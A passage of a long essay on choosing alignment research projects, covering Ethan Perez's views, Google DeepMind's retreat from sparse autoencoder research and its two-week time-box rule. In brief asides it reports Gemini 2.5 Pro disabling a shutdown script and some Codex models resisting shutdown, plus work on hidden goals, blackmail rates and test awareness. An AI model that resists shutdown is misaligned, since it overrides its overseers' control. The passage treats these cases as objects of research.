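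Parts of the interview support this criticism. Perez says he has weaker opinions than other people about which areas matter most, and that his colleagues at Anthropic draw him towards interesting problems. He does check for duplicated work by talking for half an hour with any group that seems to be doing the same thing, and he usually finds that its problem is somewhat different. If the group is working on the same problem and has made progress, he recommends joining forces or choosing another area. But this check can only find groups that have already started, and the commenter also worries about groups that would have started next year.

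Perez replied that people who don't like his research should not take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some promising research agendas have too few people working on them, so someone who works quickly and well might double the amount of good work on one. He agreed that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already get too much attention. He added that he sometimes starts from the problem, as with sleeper agents. He thinks he and the commenter probably disagree about whether alignment research is mainly short of ideas or of the work needed to turn them into results.

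He recommended a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers as a way to think about this. Dettmers (2017) argues that ideas, communication and implementation deserve equal credit for a discovery's impact, because none has much effect without the others. The people who supply each part share a third of the credit. If one person has all the ideas and 1,000 people contribute equally to implementing them, that person gets 1/3 and each implementer gets 1/3,000. With one implementer and 1,000 people with ideas, the shares are reversed. A researcher who wants a large share should therefore supply whichever of the three is scarce.

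Dettmers is dividing credit, though, which is different from measuring counterfactual impact. In his example, the only person with ideas gets a third of the credit, but there would have been no impact without them. Losing one implementer would change nothing if the other 999 could easily cover the work. His argument helps show which kind of work is more valuable, but not whether a particular project would have happened anyway.

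That depends partly on how long the field would have had to wait. Suppose a result is useful for five years and another group would have reached it six months later. Doing the project now adds half a year of use, or a tenth of the total. An original project that nobody else would attempt adds all five years if it succeeds, so it is the better choice if its chance of success exceeds 10%. If researchers can finish four quick projects in the same time, the original one needs a chance above 40%. The commenter's estimate of almost no impact is right only if others would have followed very soon or the head start had little value. Six months could matter a great deal if a safety problem is about to become urgent, which was Perez's reason for working on adversarial robustness.

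The model-written tests provide evidence for both sides. A colleague at DeepMind suggested using a model to write questions as soon as she heard about the problem, so other people could clearly have had the idea. Yet Perez began the later project with crowd workers, even though he had already seen the method work at DeepMind. Researchers can evidently overlook an obvious method for some time, even after using something like it. The commenter's case would be much stronger if several groups had independently produced similar tests within a few months of his paper.

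Perez's rough criteria for a strong collaborator show how much he relied on execution being scarce. Getting ideas to work quickly counted for 70% and setting the high-level direction for 10%, partly because he often chose the direction for junior people himself. Anthropic's larger fellowship divides the work similarly. Mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who spend four months on a project, and Anthropic cares much more about fellows' ability to carry out research than about their credentials. This suggests that its senior researchers have more ideas than they can test themselves. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, but the commenter expected such projects to produce publications, so this figure does not answer him or her.

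The ability to run experiments may also have become less scarce since the interview. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explores whether language models can speed up alignment research. If models can do more of the experimental work, a researcher's speed matters less, and choosing a question that others would have missed matters more. Perez's reply was therefore probably stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least for projects that an AI system could carry out from a two-page proposal.

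## Sparse autoencoder research at Google DeepMind, a long commitment with late checks

Perez spends about a day on an idea before asking other people what they think of it. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind worked in nearly the opposite order on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, training more than 400 for a single release, and only later ran the tests that changed its mind. Simpler tools did better on most of the practical tasks, and in March 2025 the team announced that it was cutting back on this work.

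### What the team hoped for, and what it measured

At each step, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers think many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists, but a model seems to hold far more concepts than the list has entries, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the list from a few components, which it selects from a dictionary much larger than the list. Its training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so researchers look at the texts that activate a component to work out what it might represent.

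Interest grew quickly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Even in a tiny model, Anthropic's autoencoder found three separate components for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Nanda's team hoped the technique would eventually translate any of a model's internal activity into readable concepts, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. Possible uses included explaining unexpected behaviour and catching a deceptive model.

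Researchers can't write a formula for "readable", but they can write one for "sparse". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Nanda explained that sparsity stood in for interpretability because it could be defined mathematically and therefore optimised. The team trained its autoencoders to minimise

squared reconstruction error + *λ* × number of active components,

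where *λ* sets the penalty for using more components. A higher penalty gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. The team counted a new design as progress if it had a lower error with the same number of active components.

Sparsity and reconstruction error can both mislead. The word "elephant" always starts with E, so an autoencoder can use one fewer component for it by learning "starts with E, except for elephant". This is sparser than "starts with E", but no person would call it a concept. Reconstruction error is also hard to interpret. If a model keeps 90% of its performance when it runs on the reconstruction, nobody knows whether that is enough to detect deception.

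### Scaling up first

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. It made progress on both, finding that the technique still worked on larger models and that new designs reduced the error. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, until about April 2024, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activity readable. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says much the same about the whole first half of 2024, and that things improved when the team began to ask what it could do with the technique.

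The largest investment became public that August, when Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models and some layers of a third. The set had over 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity to disk. The paper acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, and listed practical uses among the open problems.

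The team had a good reason to build so many, because few people outside large companies could afford to train their own. Much of the evidence against sparse autoencoders, including the team's own, came from experiments on this release.

### The tests that changed the team's mind

An early test applied sparse autoencoders to unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, looked for components that were often active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on harmless biology, and forced them to a negative value whenever they became active. An existing method, RMU, did better. But *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reported that a modified version of the autoencoder technique preserved harmless knowledge better than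 both RMU and the original. The first failure was therefore partly due to how the researchers had used the autoencoder, which fits Steinhardt's warning about single failed experiments.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes the team's own main test, which compared autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect a chosen concept. The team expected a probe built from a few readable autoencoder components to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

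Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used one of four jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules). They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes that used a single autoencoder component could not fit the training data. With about 20 components they fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

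The autoencoder's reconstruction lacked some of the relevant information. On new prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activity. The gap was only 0.002 on familiar prompts.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the autoencoders. The team had used them to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team corrected this before training the linear probe, so the probe benefited from the autoencoders. One commenter also objected that the test used a human definition of harm, while an autoencoder might have found the slightly different concept that the model uses. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it would refuse a request.

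### Comparisons on more tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets because a single task could have been a bad match for the technique. It tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a researcher who could already choose among several other kinds. With plenty of clean data, the researcher would have chosen the autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

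They also did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data. In one case, a component that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The study also compared eight autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers noted that newer designs had reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and warned that this error might be a poor guide to practical usefulness. The probing result is the most direct evidence against that measure, which the team had used. The study was only partly independent, since Nanda was its senior author and another member of his team co-wrote it.

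*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mainly at Stanford, provided a more independent comparison. It tested how well different methods could detect 500 concepts and steer a model towards them. The concepts came from the labels that an automated system had given to Gemma Scope's components. One baseline, difference in means, subtracts the model's average activity on examples without the concept from its average on examples with it, and uses the result as a steering vector.

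| Method | Detecting a concept (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder component, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder component, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the weakness in detection came from the components' labels, because using labelled examples to choose the component raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Selecting components this way did not improve steering. It also removes much of the appeal of a technique meant to work without labelled examples, since anyone who has them can compute the difference in means directly.

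Smith and colleagues found their own probing results disheartening, but not enough to change direction. About 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, after seeing similar results from the other groups, they decided to stop prioritising basic research on autoencoders "for the moment" and kept them as one tool among several. Nanda later said he had phrased the post slightly provocatively to push the field to invest less in autoencoders, and that people often misread it as calling them useless.

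### Where sparse autoencoders do well

In most of the practical tests, researchers had looked for a concept they could already name. Autoencoders do much better when people don't know what they are looking for. In an audit at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with access to an autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cautions that part of this success may have been a sophisticated text search, because the teams could search a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious training documents. Finding a goal without such documents would be harder.

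Nanda also cites a study in which autoencoders helped explain why people click on some newspaper headlines and not others. They produced better explanations than existing methods, at a lower cost. Autoencoders have also revealed unexpected structure inside models, such as components that track whether a model recognises a person or thing.

Simple methods can compete with autoencoders even at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found with an autoencoder that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. They could also find this flaw in the dataset with an ordinary probe, by looking at which other texts activated it most strongly, though they had found it first with the autoencoder.

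Work on the technique has continued. In December 2025, nine months after the team cut back, Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it to study how further training changes a model.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave a partial answer to the Stanford results. They labelled components by matching them with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA had in the Stanford test, though still worse than a prompt. But they kept only the best 50 or so matches for each forum, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled from the whole list. When they picked 100 components at random and used the old labels, their scores were roughly as poor as the Stanford group's. Good components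 for steering evidently exist, but researchers have to select them carefully.

As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers usually need to test by other means. They have not become the general translation of a model's activity that Nanda's team hoped for in 2023.

### What an early checkpoint could have tested

Linear probes are much older than sparse autoencoders, and labelled datasets were easy to find. The team could therefore have run a small version of its 2025 test as soon as it had one decent autoencoder for a reasonably capable model. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to probing, so the team would not have needed its largest autoencoders.

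Figures in the Gemma Scope paper give a rough idea of the computing time and storage involved. The team trained an autoencoder with 131,000 components on 8 billion tokens (pieces of words), in batches of 4,096. Each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, so training took 8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 ≈ 88,000 seconds, or about a day. Storing the activity of one part of one layer took roughly 100 tebibytes, around 0.5% of the storage used by the whole project. These figures leave out the time needed to collect the data and tune the training, and they describe a system the team had already optimised by August 2024. A first attempt in late 2023 would have been slower. Its result would also have been less clear, because a failure could have meant only that the team had not yet learned to train autoencoders properly.

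By spring 2024 that excuse was weaker, and other researchers were already looking for practical uses. Sam Marks of Anthropic recalls in a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues that he was then trying to find out what even a vague understanding of a model could achieve. He and his colleagues used autoencoder components to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions, without any data labelled by gender. A simple method based on deleting words later turned out to do well on this task too.

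A quick test could also have given the wrong answer. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that autoencoders slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect this result depended on using one dataset and a weak baseline. When their autoencoder probe used the whole prompt and the ordinary probe used only the end of it, the autoencoder probe did better on about 20% of datasets. This fell to about 9% once the ordinary probe also had a good way to use the whole prompt. A useful checkpoint in spring 2024 would have needed perhaps 20 datasets and someone trying hard to make the baseline win.

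An earlier check would also have needed a discovery task. If the team had tested only probing and steering, it would have had to drop autoencoders under a strict rule, even though they are good for discovery. The team could have planted a flaw in a dataset, such as the missing questions in its harmful prompts, and timed how quickly people found it with and without an autoencoder. This would have taken a few days and required no model with a hidden goal. A mixed result would have supported a smaller project on discovery and less work on reducing reconstruction error.

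Some researchers would reject such a checkpoint. Nanda describes colleagues who think the field gets useful tools, including autoencoders, by trying to understand everything. Others told him that autoencoders might match probes in a year and overtake them the year after. Nanda finds the first view reasonable but the second close to unfalsifiable. He thinks a method that will be valuable in two years should probably be doing something useful already. His argument is stronger for a technique that several well-funded groups have worked on for a year than for one that is two weeks old.

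### Would a deadline have helped?

In late 2023, sparse autoencoders would almost certainly have passed the two-week limit that the team now sets itself, since surprising components had turned up even in the tiny model. They would probably have passed later reviews too, because Nanda's team published improved designs in May and July 2024. If the team had measured progress by reconstruction error, it could have kept renewing a two-week limit for most of the year.

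A better measure would have helped even without a deadline. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the slow progress to the lack of proxy tasks, and the team's views changed once it had some. A deadline would have been useful mainly as a set time to ask what the error figure was supposed to predict. The team could have asked this before it trained 400 autoencoders, when the answer would have affected much more of the work.

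An early checkpoint with good tasks would probably have saved much of the effort spent reducing the error. It is less clear that the team should have cancelled Gemma Scope. Wu, Kantamneni, Jørgensen and their colleagues all relied on it, and without it they would have had to train their own autoencoders or test weaker ones. If the team had presented the release from the start as a tool for testing whether the technique worked, the resources it required would have been easier to justify. The team could then have started with a few layers and, if outside researchers found a use for them, added the rest.

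## The two-week limit of Google DeepMind's interpretability team

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, sets out rules that Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses to stop open-ended research from drifting. The team had cut back on sparse autoencoders nine months earlier. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, drops it if it shows no promise, and requires a project to pass a test to continue.

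The rules apply to exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity. In a focused project, researchers choose a North Star and a proxy task before they start, so they can measure their progress throughout. Exploratory projects start without such a measure, so researchers look for one at the end of the time-box.

### From choosing a setting to stopping

Researchers begin by choosing what the team calls a robustly useful setting, meaning a subject that looks valuable from several points of view rather than under only one theory of how to make AI safe. The team's examples include real cases of deception by deployed models, whether models have goals or beliefs, and how reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. Researchers can't know what they will find by exploring freely, but a surprise is more likely to matter in a setting that resembles future AI systems.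 The team also prefers settings that few people have studied, because more of the easy discoveries are left.

Tiny language models and models deliberately trained to misbehave do not qualify. The team worries that anyone exploring them will end up studying quirks of an artificial system, so it asks for a more convincing North Star and proxy task before starting such a project. One commenter argued that artificial models can be the better guide to the future. For example, today's models may reveal a secret when a researcher writes the first words of their answer for them, but a more capable model might expect this trick. Researchers could teach a current model about the trick and see whether it still works. The commenter and one of the post's authors largely came to agree that artificial models are good for testing a specific prediction like this one, while open exploration is better done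 on ordinary models.

The researchers then set the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls an aggressive target, and expects the right length to vary with the cost of the experiments and the number of people involved. The researchers don't need to think about proxy tasks during this time, but at least once every few days they stop to ask what the main idea is, whether they have found anything interesting, and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent.

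When the two weeks are up, the researchers look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference. They may think of this task only at that point. The team recommends talking to someone outside the project, who has not grown attached to the idea.

If researchers find no suitable task after a genuine effort, they should move to another approach or project. They may extend the exploration once, for another period fixed in advance. If both periods last two weeks, an idea gets at most four weeks without validation. The team suggests that people who validate nothing interesting in several rounds switch to focused projects for a while, because the skills they build there will make them better at exploring.

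In its answers to objections, the team also gives a looser version of the rule. Readers can treat the limit as a check-in after two weeks and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they make a conscious decision. The two versions can lead to opposite outcomes because researchers nearly always have more ideas, which is why Perez warns about projects that keep making some progress for months without a clear result. The looser version would hardly have restrained the team's work on sparse autoencoders. Only the stricter version, which allows a single extension, guarantees that researchers eventually have to produce evidence.

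### What counts as validation

The evidence can be modest. A researcher might use their hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention, and then check the prediction. But the team insists that researchers should not phrase the result purely in interpretability concepts.

Suppose researchers find an autoencoder component that seems to represent a model's awareness of being tested. They report that it influences the model's computation and that the texts that activate it are about tests. The team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from test-related prompts makes the model commit blackmail more often. The first claim is true only if the autoencoder has divided up the model's activity sensibly and the researchers have interpreted the component correctly. Either assumption could be wrong without the researchers noticing, as with the "living room" component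 that did not respond to French. Researchers can count how often the model resorts to blackmail without relying on either assumption.

Researchers can validate a hypothesis about a model without looking inside it. The team once investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. If so, clearer instructions should stop this behaviour. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

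This is a good example of a quick test that settles a question about one model, though it settled less about models in general. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not investigate these models itself, but speculates that training for programming may make them treat the script as a puzzle.

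Letting researchers choose the task after the exploration also creates a risk, because they can keep trying tasks until their insight seems to work on one. If a worthless insight has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed on any one task, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to succeed on at least one of ten. The team's rules set no limit on the number of attempts. A researcher can reduce the risk by writing down one prediction before running the experiment and testing it on unused data. This still lets them choose the task late, but not because of its result.

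A real success can have the wrong explanation too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that passing a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the task but fail at the real goal. This can be hard, as in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the test-awareness vector that researchers subtracted might also have contained concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check.

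Two weeks may be enough time to find a striking effect but not to rule out every other explanation for it. This is acceptable if passing the two-week test only means the project gets more time, but it is a problem if researchers publish the effect right away as an established finding.

The proxy task can also stop representing the real goal well. The team cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to improve it. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do extremely well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways their task could diverge from what they care about. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the approach but sees this advice as its main gap, because the team does not explain who should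 check for divergence, when, or how.

Amer's criticism matters more after the checkpoint than before it. A group can't over-optimise much in a two-week exploration, but it can if it then spends a year improving its lie detector. At each later checkpoint, the group could ask the outside colleague to invent a detector that would score well and still be useless. If the colleague succeeds easily, the group needs a new task.

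### Tentative tasks and slower fields

The team often recommends mixing focused and exploratory work, especially to people early in their careers. Researchers choose a robustly useful setting and a tentative proxy task, work on the task for a few days, and then decide whether to keep or change it. They always have a definite aim, but lose only a few days if it turns out to be a poor one.

The team did this with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model practised tasks and received rewards. Anything the model learned in this training should show up in the transcripts, but it was not obvious what to use them for. Tentative tasks included identifying strange behaviour and looking for evidence that the model knew it was being tested. The researchers found some such evidence, along with apparent frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". They report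 that the work was much less productive before they had a North Star in mind.

The team accepts that two weeks is too short for some fields, such as the development of new model architectures, where feedback takes longer, and says the time-box should be adjusted. It gives no formula, but researchers could count results instead of days. Someone whose experiments take half a day can act on 20 results, one after another, in ten working days. If each experiment is a three-day training run, the same 20 results take 60 working days, or twelve weeks. That is as long as a main project at MATS, so stopping at the checkpoint saves much less time.

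Some problems have no good proxy task in today's models. The team thinks it is very important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors (lists of numbers) rather than words, but finds this difficult to study productively because it is so unsure what such models will look like. In these cases, it usually advises waiting for more capable models. Waiting is risky when a problem becomes possible to study only shortly before it becomes dangerous. A commenter on the post suggested that researchers could continue without a proxy task if they can explain why one should be hard to find and why more work is still worthwhile. The commenter admitted that this is a much stricter requirement, since other people would find such an argument harder to check than an experiment.

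The team also thinks some people can relax the limits, such as Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which has early access to new models and excellent judgement about what to explore. The team doesn't expect many readers to be in that position.

### Does the limit give up breakthroughs?

A few discoveries may account for most of the value of basic science. If those discoveries come from exploration that nobody could have justified early on, a rule that stops projects after two or four weeks could prevent work worth far more than the time it saves. The team raises this objection itself and says it might be true. Its members disagree about how much to prioritize curiosity-driven work, but they agree that ideally some of the field would do it.

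Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who wrote the comment about Newton and Darwin, thinks the harm starts before anyone reaches a checkpoint. In his view, people who keep asking which project will have the most impact, or will produce results within ten years, steer themselves away from important science. He suspects that trying to plan a discovery this way would only create a feeling of scarcity and tension. He would like more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people predict whether an alignment method will work.

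Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. He thinks approaches such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo accepts that such work may reduce the risk, but only with luck, which he would prefer not to rely on. They therefore disagree mainly about how well people need to understand AI to make it safe, which no rule about deadlines can settle.

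A project in an important setting passes the team's test if it produces a non-obvious prediction that comes true. Newton could have made many such predictions without knowing how people would use mechanics. Darwin would have had more trouble meeting the two-week limit, since he published *On the Origin of Species* more than 20 years after he returned from his voyage on the *Beagle*.

David Bau, whose lab wrote the Northeastern course text, spoke about the team's post at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability with eyeglass-making in Venice around 1600, a craft that had already changed people's lives. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to raise the magnification of the new spyglass from about three times to twenty. He showed the city's senators ships 50 miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the spyglass at the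 sky, though doing so had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter.

Bau concludes that interpretability researchers should also ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even when there is no practical reason to. A reader objected that Galileo had not acted out of idle curiosity, because he had long struggled with whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed, added some of this background to his essay, and said he was not recommending that people spend all their time on random musings.

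Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons is a good example of research without a practical goal, but it did not take long. He first noticed the objects beside Jupiter on 7 January 1610 and worked out within about a week that they were circling the planet. He had a new instrument, a sky that almost nobody had examined with it, and observations he could repeat every clear night. A two-week limit would not have stopped him, though a requirement to show that the moons had a practical use for Venice might have.

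Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives examples of research that took much longer to become useful. People considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption, and neural networks irrelevant until recently. He wants the field to remain creative and somewhat chaotic, with ambitious long-term goals. But he also wants researchers to study phenomena that people care about and to achieve more concrete improvements in models, partly because this would win over sceptical colleagues.

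### The case for complete understanding

Other critics defend the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which Nanda's team gave up. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published four days after the team's post, gives two reasons to pursue it. First, it can be impossible to tell from a model's behaviour alone which of two explanations for it is right, for example whether the model is scheming. Second, future AI may be very different from today's, and people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will fail.

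Gao, who works at OpenAI, agrees that a field needs good feedback, but thinks ambitious research already has it. Researchers can isolate a circuit, a small set of a model's internal parts that is supposed to produce a behaviour, and then disable everything else to see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a well-known study explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the group trains new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 study examined an existing model.

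This research could easily run in two-week sprints, because some of the circuits take only a day to understand. It would have more trouble passing the team's test, which requires ambitious work, like all other work, to show results on practical tasks. A smaller circuit is progress by interpretability's own measures, and the team's experience with reconstruction error is a reason to be careful with such measures. Gao would reply that the measures are not yet good enough and that researchers should make them stricter. Gao writes that the strictest measures devised so far give every existing technique a score of zero.

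One commenter doubted that complete understanding is possible, since a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter also saw little reason to call the aim ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only to understand a model better than simpler methods allow. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from the same month, proposes a compromise: training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity and then to answer people's questions about it. The assistant would have an objective task to learn from, and would need to understand much more of the model than a person could. But researchers must train such an assistant on a great deal of data before they can judge it, so two weeks could be too short to tell whether a new design works.

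### The team's replies

The team points out that if one approach to a hard problem fails after two weeks, researchers can spend another two weeks on a different approach to it. Someone could make 13 attempts in half a year. The team sees this as a systematic search for a solution, and it answers the objection that short limits must lead to easy problems. It doesn't help with an approach that needs two months to show any results, because that approach would fail each time someone tried it for two weeks.

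The team also thinks perseverance gets too much credit. Many months of work on a difficult idea may lead to success or may be wasted, and the hard part is telling beforehand which ideas are great. In his talk on the change of direction, Nanda said that most things a researcher could try are not fruitful, so researchers need something that helps them "fail fast".

The team argues that the field does more curiosity-driven research than its value justifies, because many researchers find such work the most appealing. It therefore wants the next researcher to be more pragmatic, but does not want everyone to be. It also believes that more people persist too long than give up too early.

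The evidence for that last belief is one-sided. A team can see what it lost by spending a year with a poor measure, but not what the projects it dropped after two weeks would have produced. It could get some idea by choosing one in ten of the dropped projects at random and giving each another six weeks. If almost none produced useful results, the limit would look much safer than it does from the team's recollections alone.

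### What a two-week screen can gain and lose

The value of a checkpoint depends heavily on the projects it misses. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in five is good, a project takes eight weeks to finish, and two researchers have twelve weeks together. If they commit to their first idea, they have a 20% chance of finishing a good project. If they instead test up to two ideas for two weeks each, they still have eight weeks to finish one. Their chance rises to 1 − 0.8² = 36%, assuming they can always tell after two weeks whether an idea is good.

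If half the good ideas show nothing in two weeks, only one idea in ten is both good and quick to show it, so the chance of finding a good one falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. This is slightly worse than committing to the first idea without testing it, and every surviving project gave a quick signal. The two-week test does better than that only if it recognises at least 53% of the good ideas.

The pair can do better by making an exception to the rule. If both ideas fail the test, the pair still has eight weeks left. An idea that has failed has only a one in nine chance of being good, while a new one has a one in five chance, so they should start a third idea without testing it. The table shows the pair's chances when half the good ideas are slow to give a signal.

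| Plan for the twelve weeks | Finish a good project with a quick signal | Finish a good project with a slow signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the first idea | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Test up to two ideas, and stop if both fail | 19% | 0% | 19% |
| Test up to two ideas, then commit to an untested third if both fail | 27% | 8% | 35% |

Short tests are more useful to a permanent team, which can keep trying ideas until one passes. With the same imperfect test, the team would try ten ideas on average for each one that passed, and would need 20 + 8 = 28 weeks per good project. If it gave every idea the full eight weeks, it would need 40 weeks per good project, but half of its good projects would be slow ones that the two-week test never finds. If a slow project is worth more than about 1.9 times as much as a quick one, the team gets more value per week without the test, even though it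 finishes fewer good projects.

People who worry that short tests will prevent breakthroughs are in effect claiming that the best slow projects are worth many times more than quick ones. If they are right, it makes sense for most groups in a field to use short tests and a few to ignore them, which is close to what the team recommends. These calculations also assume that bad ideas never pass the test. If researchers can choose their proxy task afterwards, some bad ideas will pass, and the advantage of testing shrinks.

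### Criticism and changes in 2026

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger Yogesh argued that pragmatic interpretability mixes two measures of success: learning something real about a model and improving a practical result. Yogesh expects the second to take over because an improved number is easier for other people to recognise. Researchers who study a model's internals also have to compete with people who do less work by using prompts alone. The projects that survive would then be those that beat a simple method, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

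The team's rules partly avoid this. When a project aims at understanding, researchers can pass by making a correct prediction, without outperforming every other method. But the team also says that in practice most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about methods, and it considers it crucial to compare those with simple alternatives. Yogesh's worry therefore applies to much of the work the team expects to be useful.

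*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, offers a possible example of what short limits could miss. Cammarata spent many months studying the individual neurons of image and language models. In October 2026 he argued that researchers had misread the evidence that models pack unrelated concepts together, which was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders. The best-known case was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, people can easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, up from almost none.

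The team's rules would probably have discouraged this project from the start, because an old image model is hardly a robustly useful setting. Cammarata might have reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron within two weeks and correctly predicted that other V shapes would activate it. But this would be a claim about a neuron, stated in interpretability's own terms, and wouldn't show whether anyone can make a model behave better.

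Whether stopping Cammarata under the rules would have been a mistake depends on how much his result is worth, which other researchers dispute. Newsroom America reports that Potts, though sympathetic to long-term work, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. If Cammarata is right, however, complete understanding is a more realistic goal than Nanda's team believed when they gave up on it.

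The team's argument about the next researcher also depends on what everyone else is doing. In 2025 it thought most of the field was not pragmatic, though it found it hard to tell whether too many people were attempting complete reverse-engineering. By November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) listed pragmatic interpretability as one of six established research orientations. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Now that both teams favour nearer-term results, one more researcher has less reason to join them than in December 2025 and more reason to spend six months on a question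 that has no proxy task yet.

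## Three projects that moved from early results to a paper

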